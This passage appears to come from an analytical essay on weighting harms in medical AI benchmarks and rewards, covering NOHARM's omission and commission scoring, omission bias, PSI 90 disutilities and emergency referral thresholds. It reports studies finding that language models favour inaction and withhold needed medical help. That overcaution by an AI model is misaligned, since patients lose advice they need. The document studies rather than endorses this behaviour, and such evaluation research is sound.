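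Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every action on a two-sided scale from 1 to 9, without seeing one another's ratings. The upper end of the scale measures the harm of leaving an action out, and the lower end measures the harm of taking it. The terms mild, moderate and severe follow the WHO definitions.

| Rating | What it means | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving it out risks severe harm | 24 |
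| 8 | Leaving it out risks moderate harm | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving it out risks mild harm | 1 |
| 4–6 | Benefit and harm are too close to call | one third |
| 3 | Taking it risks mild harm | 1 |
| 2 | Taking it risks moderate harm | 8 |
| 1 | Taking it risks severe harm | 24 |

An action counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it so. Wu and colleagues adopted this rule because severe errors dominate the scores and because judgements of severe harm are "inherently noisy". They report that the raters were concordant on 95.5% of the clearly appropriate and inappropriate actions. But their test of concordance is loose enough that ratings of 7, 8 and 9 pass it, even though one physician foresees mild harm and another severe harm. The unanimity rule limits how much such disagreements distort the scores, but it misses some dangerous errors. An omission that two physicians think could kill doesn't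 count as severe if the third expects moderate harm.

### Scoring one case

NOHARM's main score combines two quantities, which the severity weights turn into weighted sums. Recall is the share of needed advice that the answer gives, and precision is the share of the answer's advice that the patient needed:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{weight of needed actions recommended}}{\text{weight of all needed actions}}$$

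$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{weight of needed actions recommended}}{\text{weight of all actions recommended}}$$

Omissions lower recall, and commissions lower precision. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

This example of the heartburn case uses invented ratings and takes the middle one where the physicians differ. Diet advice gets a generous 7, the lowest rating for a needed action.

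| Action | Ratings | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance now | 9, 9, 9 | 24 |
| Rest and don't drive | 8, 8, 9 | 8 |
| Watch for a further warning sign | 7, 7, 8 | 1 |
| Eat smaller meals, and not before bed | 7, 7, 7 | 1 |
| Take diclofenac | 1, 2, 2 | 8 |

The four needed actions have a total weight of 34. The no-ambulance answer recommends actions with a combined weight of only 10, so its recall is 10/34. The diclofenac answer recommends all four actions but adds harmful advice with a weight of 8, so its precision is 34/42.

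| Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No ambulance | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Diclofenac | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| No diet advice | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

If the no-ambulance answer had included "see a doctor if it doesn't settle" and the judge had given it half credit, recall would have risen to 22/34, or 0.65. This is a large gain, even though the added advice would still leave the patient at home.

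Part of the gap between the no-ambulance and diclofenac answers comes from their weights, since one physician rated diclofenac 1 and the other two rated it 2. But suppose all three had rated it 1, so that both errors weighed 24. The diclofenac answer would score 0.74, still far above 0.45. This follows from the formula. If the needed actions weigh *T* in total and an otherwise perfect answer makes one error of weight *w*, then

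$$F_1=\frac{2(T-w)}{2T-w}\ \text{for an omission,}\qquad F_1=\frac{2T}{2T+w}\ \text{for a commission.}$$

The score for the omission is always lower, because an answer that leaves out a needed action also loses the credit for it. The additive rule used with HealthBench treats the two errors equally, so the missing ambulance and the diclofenac each lower the score by 0.40. A designer who copies NOHARM's weights into an F1 reward therefore penalises omissions more heavily than commissions, perhaps without meaning to.

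### What NOHARM found

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes using panels of language models to grade harm, summarizes the latest results for 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before they answer. Wu and colleagues report a severe-harm rate, the share of cases with at least one severe error, of 2.9% for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. A control that always reassured the patient and recommended nothing else had a rate of 37%.

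The control does nothing, so its mistakes are essentially all omissions, and its results imply that roughly 37 of every 100 cases contain something an adviser must not leave out. Compared with the control, the worst system cut the severe-harm rate by about a third and the best cut it by 92%. A model that tries to avoid harm by saying as little as possible would therefore do very badly on this benchmark.

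Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and their share was higher among weaker systems. An earlier version of the study, which tested 31 models under a different scoring rule, put the share at 76.6%. In that version, omissions also made up 63.9% of the severe errors of a control that picked actions at random. Much of the predominance of omissions therefore comes from the action lists and from answers recommending only a few of the available actions. The models' share of omissions was still higher than chance would explain, but only by 12.7 percentage points in the earlier version.

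Wu and colleagues also tried having one model review another's advice. This helped when the final reviewer was a strong model, and reviewing a different model's answer outperformed self-review by an average of 2.6 percentage points.

The cases are mostly puzzling but non-urgent problems from outpatient clinics, so the rates may not hold for emergencies or hospital wards. A physician also wrote each original question, and a worried patient would probably supply less information.

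### Are the omissions real?

The judge often marks advice as omitted when an answer implies it without spelling it out. A specialist who reads "start treatment and monitor as usual" may know which blood tests that involves, but the answer could still lose points for each one. Wu and colleagues accept that it may be wrong to call these the model's errors. They suggest the mistake would belong to a clinician who followed the answer as though it were a complete consultation. They also report that the judge's matching of answers to actions agreed closely with physicians' (kappa above 0.8). This is good evidence that the judge applies the lists as a physician would, but it doesn't show whether a physician using the answer would have forgotten the blood tests.

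Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which language models and general physicians may not treat as part of the job. Wu and colleagues reply that the instructions explicitly asked for both, and that any resulting bias would lower every system's score in the same way. This reply supports the ranking of systems more than the absolute rates. But not all the severe errors involved counselling or follow-up. In the earlier version, the best models did better partly because they missed fewer important diagnostic tests.

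A longer answer can also cover more of the list. Its extra advice lowers precision, but only slightly if the added actions are equivocal, because those count at a third weight. Wu and colleagues checked the effect of length by rescoring the systems with a penalty for it. The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between the two sets of scores. The answers came from a prompt that asked for about 200 words, which leaves little room for padding, so the check shows only that modest differences in length don't explain which system came top. Training a model on the score would reward it for stating every implied step and adding every follow-up reminder. The advice to call an ambulance could then appear far down a long answer.

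A randomised trial within the study suggests that even physicians pass over good advice. Generalist physicians worked through NOHARM cases, some of them with GPT-5.4 as an assistant. AI help significantly improved their plans, but many physicians hardly used it. Physicians wrote to the assistant on 222 occasions, sending 1.8 messages on average, and sending more messages was not associated with a better score. The transcripts contained many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. If they had adopted everything the assistant proposed, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the assistant's advice alone.

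The physicians may have overlooked useful advice, or they may have considered it and judged it unnecessary. In the second case, the lists require more than a sensible doctor would write down. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and both are probably true of some cases.

### Omissions in ordinary care

Omissions also outnumbered commissions in a study of medical records, *Sins of omission* (Hayward, Asch and colleagues, 2005). Physicians read the full records of 621 patients at health systems run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs and described any problems they found, which the researchers then sorted into omissions and commissions. Of the 2,917 errors the physicians identified, 95.7% were cases of too little care, commonly inadequate testing, incomplete histories and examinations, or missing medication. The physicians rated only 27 errors as highly serious, and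 26 of these were omissions.

Those figures suggest that omissions are dangerous mainly because they are so common. About 0.9% of the omissions were highly serious, compared with about 0.8% of the commissions, though only one commission was highly serious. In NOHARM's earlier version, by contrast, omissions made up half of all harmful errors but three quarters of the severe ones. In both studies, a scoring rule that counted only harmful recommendations would have missed most of the serious errors.

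Reviewers reading a record also need some idea of what should have happened, so the Veterans Affairs figures depend on a list too, though an unwritten one. Some errors presumably never reached the records, such as a wrong injection that nobody noticed, whereas a missing annual test is easy to spot afterwards.

### Should equal harm carry equal weight?

NOHARM's scale gives severe harm a weight of 24 whether an answer causes it or fails to prevent it. Many people would judge the two differently. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, wrote pairs of scenarios in which someone did harm either by acting or by failing to act, with the same intentions, motives and consequences. Their subjects often rated the omission as less immoral, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Those who did so also tended to say that omissions don't cause outcomes.

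The best-known medical example comes from Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*. They asked 20 people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevented it but had fatal side effects. The subjects gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who only wanted the child to survive should have accepted up to 9 deaths per 10,000, but the average answer was 5.5. In another version, the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so any deaths among vaccinated children would be from flu. The average rose to 7.1, although the risk of death was the same. This was still below 9, so something other than the side effects must explain part of the reluctance.

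Ritov and Baron also recount a scenario from the Spranca study in which a disease kills 20% of patients and a treatment cures it but kills 15%. In 13% of cases, subjects refused the treatment because they didn't want to be responsible for causing deaths. The effect was just as strong when they imagined themselves as the physician.

It is less clear how widespread the bias is. Ritov and Baron write that most subjects in these studies did not show it, and that people in positions of responsibility sometimes show the opposite bias. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccination studies show either an omission or a bias. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, by contrast, describes the bias in medical decisions as robust. Raters who grade errors may be especially prone to it, because they see only the worse outcomes.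 Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, found that people always judged acts more harshly than omissions when the worse outcome resulted, but that the difference shrank or reversed when the better outcome did.

Evidence about clinicians is limited. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a literature review, found three articles on omission bias. In one, a case report on a 15-year-old boy, the doctors reflected that they had given more weight to the danger of bleeding from an anticoagulant than to the danger of letting a clot spread. Surgeons may err in the opposite direction. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* identified commission bias, a preference for acting, in three studies and linked it to direct harm to patients. So a panel of physicians could set severity weights that favor either action or inaction, depending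 on who is on it.

The evidence for language models is stronger, though it comes from moral dilemmas and not from medical consultations. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that 285 Americans answered the same 22 dilemmas as the models. In the moral dilemmas among them, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. In a later experiment with more realistic dilemmas, the models still showed the bias but the human participants didn't, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

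A model might favour inaction because it prefers the outcome that inaction brings. To test whether models favour inaction itself, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, asked about each dilemma twice. In one version a friend will put down an injured deer only if told to, and in the other the friend will do it unless stopped. A model that advises against stepping in both times leaves the deer to suffer in one version and lets it die quickly in the other, so it must be favouring inaction itself. Eight models did this in 6% to 55% of 218 scenarios, and the larger model had the lower rate in each of three families. The average was 30% in these scenarios, which were selected as likely to expose the bias, and 17% in a random sample from the wider pool. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but showed the opposite bias in 23% of scenarios, choosing to intervene both times.

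The omissions in NOHARM should not be attributed to this bias, because a model that leaves out a blood test may have failed to identify it as an option. The bias matters more when a language model drafts a rubric or judges how bad an error is, because the bias could then make the penalties for omissions too small.

Calling the preference a bias assumes that the distinction between acting and not acting has no moral weight of its own. Ritov and Baron argue for that assumption. They accept that harmful acts usually deserve more blame than harmful omissions, because acts more often involve bad intentions and less often result from ignorance. But those differences disappear once the decision maker knows the consequences of both options. If you must either kill five people or let ten die, and all of them are chosen at random from the same population, each member of that population is safer if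 you act and would want you to.

Philosophers who think that causing harm is worse than allowing it usually answer with examples. In one, a surgeon kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save five others. More people survive, yet hardly anyone approves. On this view, a person's right not to be harmed is stronger than their claim to be helped. Ritov and Baron object that this relies on intuition, whose reliability is in dispute. Their objection seems hasty, because their own argument relies on the intuition that people's preferences about risk should settle the matter.

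Medical advice differs from the surgeon's case because the surgeon sacrifices one person for others. When a chatbot recommends a risky treatment to someone who needs it, the danger and the benefit fall on the same person. An adviser also differs from a bystander, because an adviser's omission can leave patients worse off than if they hadn't asked. For example, a patient who asks about jaw pain and gets a confident answer about antacids may stop looking for help. The distinction between omission and commission has more force across many patients, because a model that urges treatment more often will injure some people who would have been fine in order to save others who wouldn't.

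Giving omissions and commissions of equal severity equal weight is therefore a reasonable starting point for a reward. Someone who believes that causing harm is worse can multiply the penalty for every commission by an openly stated factor, such as 1.5. Leaving the severity grades unchanged keeps that moral judgement separate from the clinical estimates. There may also be pressure to set the factor for the wrong reasons. *The omission strategy* proposes that people choose omissions partly because they expect others to condemn them less. A company can expect to be judged the same way, since a transcript recommending diclofenac would be more damaging evidence against it than one that fails to mention an ambulance.

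## From severity grades to numerical weights

Severity grades rank errors but don't measure how far apart they are. Physicians may all agree that severe harm is worse than moderate harm without knowing whether one severe error is worse than four moderate ones. A reward adds errors up, so whoever designs it has to decide.

Severity grades form an ordinal scale, which means they give only an order. Any numbers that keep the order represent the grades equally well, so mild, moderate and severe could be 1, 8 and 24 or 1, 5 and 25. But the choice can reverse which of two responses earns the higher reward, even when the grades stay the same. At 1:8:24, the ratio NOHARM uses, four moderate errors (32) are worse than one severe error (24). At 1:5:25, the severe error (25) is worse than the four moderate ones (20).

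The weights therefore determine how many errors of one grade count as much as one error of another. Under 1:8:24, one severe error counts as much as three moderate errors or 24 mild ones. Only the ratios between the weights affect the standard reward, because the weights appear in both its numerator and its denominator. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the reward unchanged.

Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, tries to avoid deciding how many mild errors equal a severe one. Each answer is scored by its worst feature on a scale from 0 to 5, on the grounds that severity is "ordinal, not additive". A second severe error doesn't change this score, so Doshi also counts how many kinds of risky language each answer contains. But Doshi then averages the grades across three judges and 200 patient questions, which treats the steps between grades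 as equal, since a 5 and a 1 have the same mean as two 3s. GRPO also takes averages when it subtracts the group's mean. Using grades as rewards makes the distances between them meaningful, even if nobody chose those distances.

### Points that experts choose

Most medical benchmarks get their weights by asking experts. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, has the same 10-point limits as HealthBench and asks rubric writers to judge "clinical and informational importance", which mixes harm with usefulness. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for giving no transparent rationale for ranking one element above another. Its own rubrics come from clinical guidelines, which makes them easier to trace, but the strength of the evidence for a recommendation doesn't measure the harm from ignoring it.

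Explaining why one error is worse than another does not determine how much more weight it should get. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which tests advice on matching cancer drugs to a tumour's mutations, gives its largest weight, 0.30, to wrongly approving an unsupported therapy, on the grounds that this error actively endorses a harmful treatment. Two other components get 0.20 each. That reason supports giving false approval the largest weight, but it would equally support a weight of 0.60.

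A committee can at least remove one person's quirks. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB). Seven senior clinicians, three medical informatics experts and two specialists in language models agreed over three rounds on 30 kinds of task and a risk level from 1 to 5 for each. Each task's weight is its risk level, so a level 5 task, such as emergency care for a heart attack, counts five times as much as a level 1 task. The committee's agreement is good evidence for the order of the tasks, but the five-to-one ratio comes only from numbering the grades 1 to 5.

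Nine of the CSEDB researchers work for Medlinker, a Chinese company whose model, MedGPT, came first. MedGPT's lead was larger on the heavily weighted questions, so steeper weights would have increased its overall margin. This is a good reason to publish results under several weightings, though it isn't evidence that anyone chose the weights to suit the model.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether models withhold help that patients need. Gringras, a physician, set the severity weights alone, from 4.0 for emergencies where minutes matter to 1.0 for control cases where caution is correct. Three of the main hypothesis tests gave the same result with and without the weights, so readers who disagree with the weights can still accept those findings.

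In the training experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, the rubric labels each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall, and the researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. Pitfalls are worded positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so an answer receives the 0.9 for avoiding the error. One of their published rubrics concerns a patient with severe acidosis who needs sodium bicarbonate. The language model that drafted it gave 5 points to each essential criterion and -1 to the pitfall of not mentioning the danger of overcorrection. That pitfall counts a fifth as much as an essential criterion in the draft, but nine tenths as much under the hand-assigned weights.

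*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which scores summaries of clinical evidence, derives a weight from a comparison. It deducts 6 points for a fabricated citation so that the fabrication outweighs the 5 points for getting both the direction and the size of an effect right. Experts can judge a comparison like this more easily than a number alone. In the heartburn rubric, for example, an answer that leaves out the ambulance loses 10 points, the same as one that leaves out five pieces of diet advice worth 2 points each. A physician who finds that equivalence absurd can tell that the weights are wrong.

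The table below compares published weights. It includes *MedPRMBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot faulty steps in medical reasoning, and *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case.

| Source | What carries the weight | Weights | Heaviest to lightest | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Actions, by harm | 24, 8, 1 | 24:1 | Stable rankings |
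| *MedPRMBench* | Reasoning steps, by how critical they are | 1.0, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | 10:1 | Equal steps between grades |
| Wang and colleagues | Tasks, by risk | 5 to 1 | 5:1 | Committee consensus |
| *No-Harm-Jury* | Seven kinds of harm | 0.25 to 0.05 | 5:1 | Researchers' judgement |
| Gringras | Scenarios, by urgency | 4.0 to 1.0 | 4:1 | One physician's judgement |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Criteria, by importance | 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 | 3.3:1 | Researchers' judgement |
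| *ClinConsensus* | Criteria | All equal | 1:1 | Weighting left to future work |

The comparison leaves out NOHARM's weight for equivocal actions, which have no harm grade. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because some weights apply to a whole scenario and others to a single error. Still, several ratios fall between 3 and 5, which probably reflects the scales people find comfortable more than any belief about patients. Hardly anyone would say that a death is only five times as bad as a day of nausea. *No-Harm-Jury* states that its weights don't come from an empirical study. It recommends a Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds, before anyone relies on the weights.

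### Ratios tuned for stable rankings

NOHARM's 1:8:24 came from a computer search. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights, ranked the systems under each, and checked how much the ranking changed when they moved to a neighbouring combination. They measured the change with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

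They chose the lowest weights that reached a Kendall's tau of 0.95. At that value, about 97.5% of pairs of systems keep their order if there are no ties.

Because the ranking is stable, someone who prefers slightly different weights will see nearly the same systems at the top. That justifies the leaderboard, but not the claim that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm. Weights of 1:1,000:1,000,000 would probably pass the same test, because severe errors would decide almost every comparison and small changes to the weights would hardly affect the ranking. Taking the lowest weights that pass is a sensible way to choose among stable combinations, but it isn't based on what happens to patients.

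Training also requires the ranking of individual answers to stay stable when the weights change. NOHARM ranks systems over many cases, whereas GRPO compares a handful of answers to one prompt. If one answer contained one severe error and another contained four moderate ones, the first would score better under 1:8:24 and the second under 1:5:25, even if every system kept its place on the leaderboard.

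Wu and colleagues compare their score to the AHRQ's composite measure of hospital safety, which also weights events by harm. The comparison makes NOHARM's weights seem better grounded than they are, because AHRQ bases its weights on what happened to patients.

### PSI 90: weights from outcomes and preferences

Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90) combines ten kinds of hospital complication into one number, which Medicare uses in programmes that adjust hospitals' payments. For each complication, AHRQ divides a hospital's rate by the rate expected for its patients. It moves the ratio towards the national average if a hospital has too few patients for a reliable estimate, and then takes a weighted average of the ten ratios.

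The weights used to depend only on how often each complication occurred nationally. Accidental punctures during surgery made up 43.9% of the total and hip fractures after falls 0.18%, because punctures were common and hip fractures rare. Zrelak, Utter and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating harms into the weighting of the revised Agency for Healthcare Research*, replaced that scheme with this formula for the weight of complication *q*:

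$$w_q=\frac{V_q\sum_h E_{qh}D_{qh}}{\sum_{k}V_k\sum_h E_{kh}D_{kh}}$$

$V_q$ is the volume, or number of times the complication occurs. $E_{qh}$ is the excess harm, or how much more often patients suffer consequence *h* if they have the complication. $D_{qh}$ is the disutility of that consequence, or the share of a patient's remaining quality of life that it takes away, from 0 (none) to 1 (death). The denominator adds up the same product for every complication, so the weights sum to 1.

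Zrelak and colleagues estimated the excess harms from Medicare claims for about 6.5 million patients in 2012 and 2013. They compared patients who had a complication with similar patients who didn't, and followed both groups for up to a year. When patients with the complication did better on some consequence, the researchers counted the excess harm for that consequence as zero.

The disutilities were harder to get, because published studies covered only some of the consequences. The researchers asked 11 clinicians, three nurses and eight physicians, to rank the whole list without seeing one another's answers. They averaged each consequence's rank and rescaled it to *X*, between 0 and 1. They then fitted a curve through the consequences that already had a published utility *Y*, which is 1 minus the disutility:

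$$Y=1.74X^3-3.72X^2+2.98X+0.004$$

The rankings gave only the order of the consequences, so the researchers used published utilities to set the distances between them and the curve to fill in the missing values. A consequence halfway up the ranking has a utility of 0.78 on this curve, or a disutility of 0.22. The clinicians then reviewed the results, and the researchers lowered several disutilities that seemed too high for harms that pass quickly.

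Death has a disutility of 1.000, continuing dialysis 0.326, a nursing-home stay of 26 days or more 0.250, and readmission to hospital within 30 days 0.010. One death weighs as much as about three patients continuing dialysis, or 100 readmissions. Each extra day in hospital has a disutility of 0.0003. The average Medicare patient was 71 and could expect to live to 79. One day is about 0.00034 of those eight years, so a day in hospital counts as almost a day of life lost.

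As an example, the table shows the published excess harms multiplied by the disutilities for two complications, haemorrhage around the time of surgery and kidney injury that needs dialysis.

| Consequence | Disutility | Excess after haemorrhage | Harm | Excess after kidney injury | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.000 | 4.5% | 0.0452 | 32.7% | 0.3269 |
| Continuing dialysis | 0.326 | none | 0 | 4.3% | 0.0140 |
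| Long nursing-home stay | 0.250 | 3.1% | 0.0077 | 2.9% | 0.0074 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.010 | 4.7% | 0.0005 | 6.3% | 0.0006 |
| Extra days in hospital | 0.0003 a day | 5.1 days | 0.0015 | 11.4 days | 0.0034 |
| Other | | | 0.0017 | | 0.0053 |
| **Total per event** | | | **0.057** | | **0.358** |

In AHRQ's *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90)* (2025), kidney injury has a larger weight than haemorrhage (0.0507 against 0.0338) because it is about six times as harmful, even though haemorrhage is about four times as common.

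Death accounts for 80% of the total for haemorrhage and 91% for kidney injury. The weights therefore mostly measure extra deaths, and the clinicians' rankings matter much less than one would expect from such an elaborate procedure. The two percentages are not fully comparable, because Zrelak and colleagues counted deaths within 30 days for haemorrhage but within 180 days for kidney injury, which left more time for extra deaths to appear.

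AHRQ changed the definitions of some complications when it moved away from frequency-only weights, so the effect of the new weights is easy to misread. The middle column below applies frequency-only weights to the new definitions to isolate the effect of counting harm.

| Complication | Old version, frequency only | New definitions, frequency only | New definitions, with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental puncture | 43.9% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
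| Blood clots | 33.8% | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Haemorrhage | not included | 25.7% | 8.5% |
| Respiratory failure | not included | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Sepsis | 5.7% | 12.0% | 21.6% |
| Kidney injury | not included | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Hip fracture | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The new definition removed nearly all the weight given to accidental punctures. Counting harm cut the weight of haemorrhage by two thirds and nearly doubled that of sepsis. Surprisingly, it slightly lowered the weight of hip fracture, even though Zrelak and colleagues had given that tiny weight as a reason for the reform. The rise in hip fracture's weight from 0.2% to 1.0% came from the other changes.

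A reward based on this method should use the totals per event, 0.358 and 0.057, without multiplying them by volume. PSI 90 multiplies by volume because dividing each rate by its expected value removes the difference between common and rare complications. In training, the model loses reward every time it makes an error, so common errors already count more often, and multiplying by volume would count frequency twice.

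Even a model built on real outcomes needs to be updated. The 2025 weights use hospital volumes from 2020 to 2022, but the harm estimates still come from the 2012 and 2013 claims. AHRQ's *Quality Indicator User Guide* (2024) notes that the fall indicator now covers more than hip fractures, but its harm weight is still based on them.

### The heartburn answers, and the missing data

Here is the same calculation for the three faulty heartburn answers. It assumes that 1,000 people send the message, 200 of them are having a heart attack, and everyone follows the answer they get. The numbers of extra cases, compared with the good answer, are invented, as are the disutilities for heart failure and heartburn. The other two disutilities come from PSI 90.

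| Consequence | Disutility | No ambulance | Diclofenac | No diet advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.000 | 20 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Lasting heart failure | 0.200 | 30 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.010 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| A month of avoidable heartburn | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **Total harm** | | **26.4** | **0.55** | **0.10** |

On these figures, leaving out the ambulance is 48 times as bad as recommending diclofenac and 264 times as bad as leaving out the diet advice. The illustrative rubric set those ratios at 1 and 5. A full account of triage would also include the unnecessary ambulance trips that the no-ambulance answer spares the other 800 people.

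These totals already include likelihood, so a designer shouldn't multiply them by it again.

PSI 90 could replace invented numbers with claims data. Developers of medical chatbots mostly can't, for three reasons.

First, they rarely know who follows the advice. Gringras cites a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which people using language models did no better than a control group, although the models on their own identified the condition 94.9% of the time. If only half the people who read "call an ambulance now" call, the good answer prevents half as much harm, and the total for leaving that sentence out falls from 26.4 to 13.2.

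Second, developers don't know what the person would have done without the model's answer. Someone whose partner was already about to call for help loses little from a bad answer. PSI 90 handled this by comparing each group of patients with similar patients who had no complication, but a chat log contains no such comparison group.

Third, nobody routinely connects a conversation to a hospital record, so the developer doesn't find out whether the pain was heartburn or whether the patient survived.

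Published studies can fill part of the gap. Doshi collects several, including one in which patients who interrupted a common kind of blood thinner had 21.6 clotting events per 100 patient-years, compared with 1.0 otherwise. In another, sending people with heart attacks through primary care nearly doubled the time they took to reach hospital. Such figures measure what happens after a patient acts, so they could be used to estimate the excess harm from an answer that says "stop your blood thinner", provided the patients in the study resemble the people asking. The share of readers who would follow that advice is still a guess.

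### Whose preferences

A small convenience sample of clinicians, with no patients, ranked the consequences for PSI 90. Zrelak and colleagues acknowledge this and write that a better panel would be large and diverse and include patients. CSEDB and IatroBench did not include patients in judging severity either. CSEDB used a committee of clinicians and technical experts, and IatroBench used one physician.

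A sensible approach would take the probabilities from clinicians and outcome data, and the disutilities from patients or the public. Clinicians are the right people to estimate how often delayed care for a heart attack leads to heart failure, but they have no special authority on whether living with heart failure is a fifth as bad as dying. PSI 90 partly follows this approach, because the published utilities that anchor its curve include a survey of the general public. A single score from -10 to +10 doesn't allow this separation, because the physician has to make both judgements at once.

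Someone also has to decide which harms count. Wu and colleagues told their raters to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore cost. *No-Harm-Jury* also counts economic harm, loss of privacy and restrictions on the patient's choices. An answer that sends an uninsured patient for an unnecessary scan would be penalized more under the second approach. Neither clinical data nor a stable ranking can show which approach is right.

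The weights could also vary by patient. PSI 90 doesn't adjust its disutilities for age or other illnesses. Someone with eight years to live would lose about 2,900 days by dying, and someone with 50 years would lose about 18,000, so a short hospital stay should weigh less against a risk of death when the patient is young. The weights could also reflect what patients want. Someone with a terminal illness who has decided against returning to hospital may not regard the failure to recommend an ambulance as a severe omission.

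GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so age-adjusted weights represent how much of one harm a patient should accept to avoid another harm to the same patient. This reduces the concern that adjusting for age values some people's lives above others'. Rubrics for individual cases can include such weights, but only if the message contains the relevant facts, and many patients won't mention their age or what they have decided about treatment.

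### False precision and ranges

Critics can fairly object that stating a disutility to three decimal places, such as 0.326, gives a false impression of knowledge when some of the neighbouring values rest on 11 people's rankings and a fitted curve. Perhaps it would be more honest to assign no weights.

But leaving out explicit weights still weights every error equally. When *ClinConsensus* counts 30 criteria equally, a missed emergency lowers the score exactly as much as a missed point about communication. Equal weights are at least as precise as 1:8:24 and harder to defend. The benchmark's documentation acknowledges that equal criteria don't capture how errors differ in severity.

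The better reply to the objection is to state a range for each number and check which conclusions hold across that range. Zrelak and colleagues varied every disutility at random by up to 15% in 1,000 simulations, and more than 98% of hospitals stayed in the same quarter of the ranking. That is reassuring, but 15% is a narrow range for numbers supported by so little evidence. A wider test of one value is easy to do by hand. Doubling the disutility of continuing dialysis to 0.652 raises the harm of a kidney injury by only about 4%, because deaths account for most of the total.

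It also helps to check how far a number would have to move to reverse a conclusion. In the 2025 table, kidney injury outweighs haemorrhage as long as its harm per event stays above about 0.238. With everything else fixed, its excess deaths would have to fall from 33 to below 21 per 100 patients to reverse this ranking. The statistical uncertainty in the claims data is much smaller than that, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29 to 36, but measuring deaths at 30 days instead of 180 might lower the figure enough.

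The same approach works for the heartburn answers. Suppose leaving out the ambulance causes between 5 and 40 extra deaths per 1,000 people, and recommending diclofenac causes between 0.05 and 4. With the other figures unchanged, leaving out the ambulance is between about 3 and 230 times as bad as recommending the drug. That range is too wide to justify reporting a single figure of 48. But leaving out the ambulance is worse across the whole range, so the illustrative rubric is wrong to penalize the two errors equally. NOHARM's ratio of 24 to 8 for severe and moderate harm is just inside the range. Its ratio of 24 to 1 for severe and mild harm is much too low on these figures, because leaving out the ambulance is at least 114 times as bad as leaving out the diet advice.

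A developer can let others run such checks by publishing the grades and the judge's verdicts separately from the weights. AHRQ already lets users of its software replace the PSI 90 weights with their own. For a reward, the most useful check is to rescore a sample of the model's answers under the lowest and highest plausible weights and look for pairs whose ranking reverses. Physicians can then concentrate on those pairs, since the others are ranked the same way under either set of weights.

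## Missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals

A severity weight has an exact meaning when the decision is whether to send someone to emergency care, because an adviser can make only two mistakes. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage is advising more. The ratio of the harm from a missed emergency to the harm from an unnecessary referral determines how probable an emergency has to be before the adviser should refer.

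### The referral threshold

Let $p$ be the probability of an emergency, $C_M$ the cost of missing one and $C_U$ the cost of an unnecessary referral. Both costs are relative to the right decision for that patient, so correct advice costs nothing. Advice to stay at home goes wrong only if there is an emergency, so its expected cost is $pC_M$. A referral goes wrong only if there isn't one, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C_U$. Referring is better when $pC_M>(1-p)C_U$, which rearranges to

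$$p>\frac{C_U}{C_U+C_M}=\frac{1}{1+r},\qquad r=\frac{C_M}{C_U}$$

where $r$ is the cost ratio. Suppose, as before, that one in five people who send the heartburn message is having a heart attack.

| Cost ratio | Refer above | Advice at a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1/2 (50%) | Stay at home |
| 5:1 | 1/6 (16.7%) | Call an ambulance |
| 10:1 | 1/11 (9.1%) | Call an ambulance |

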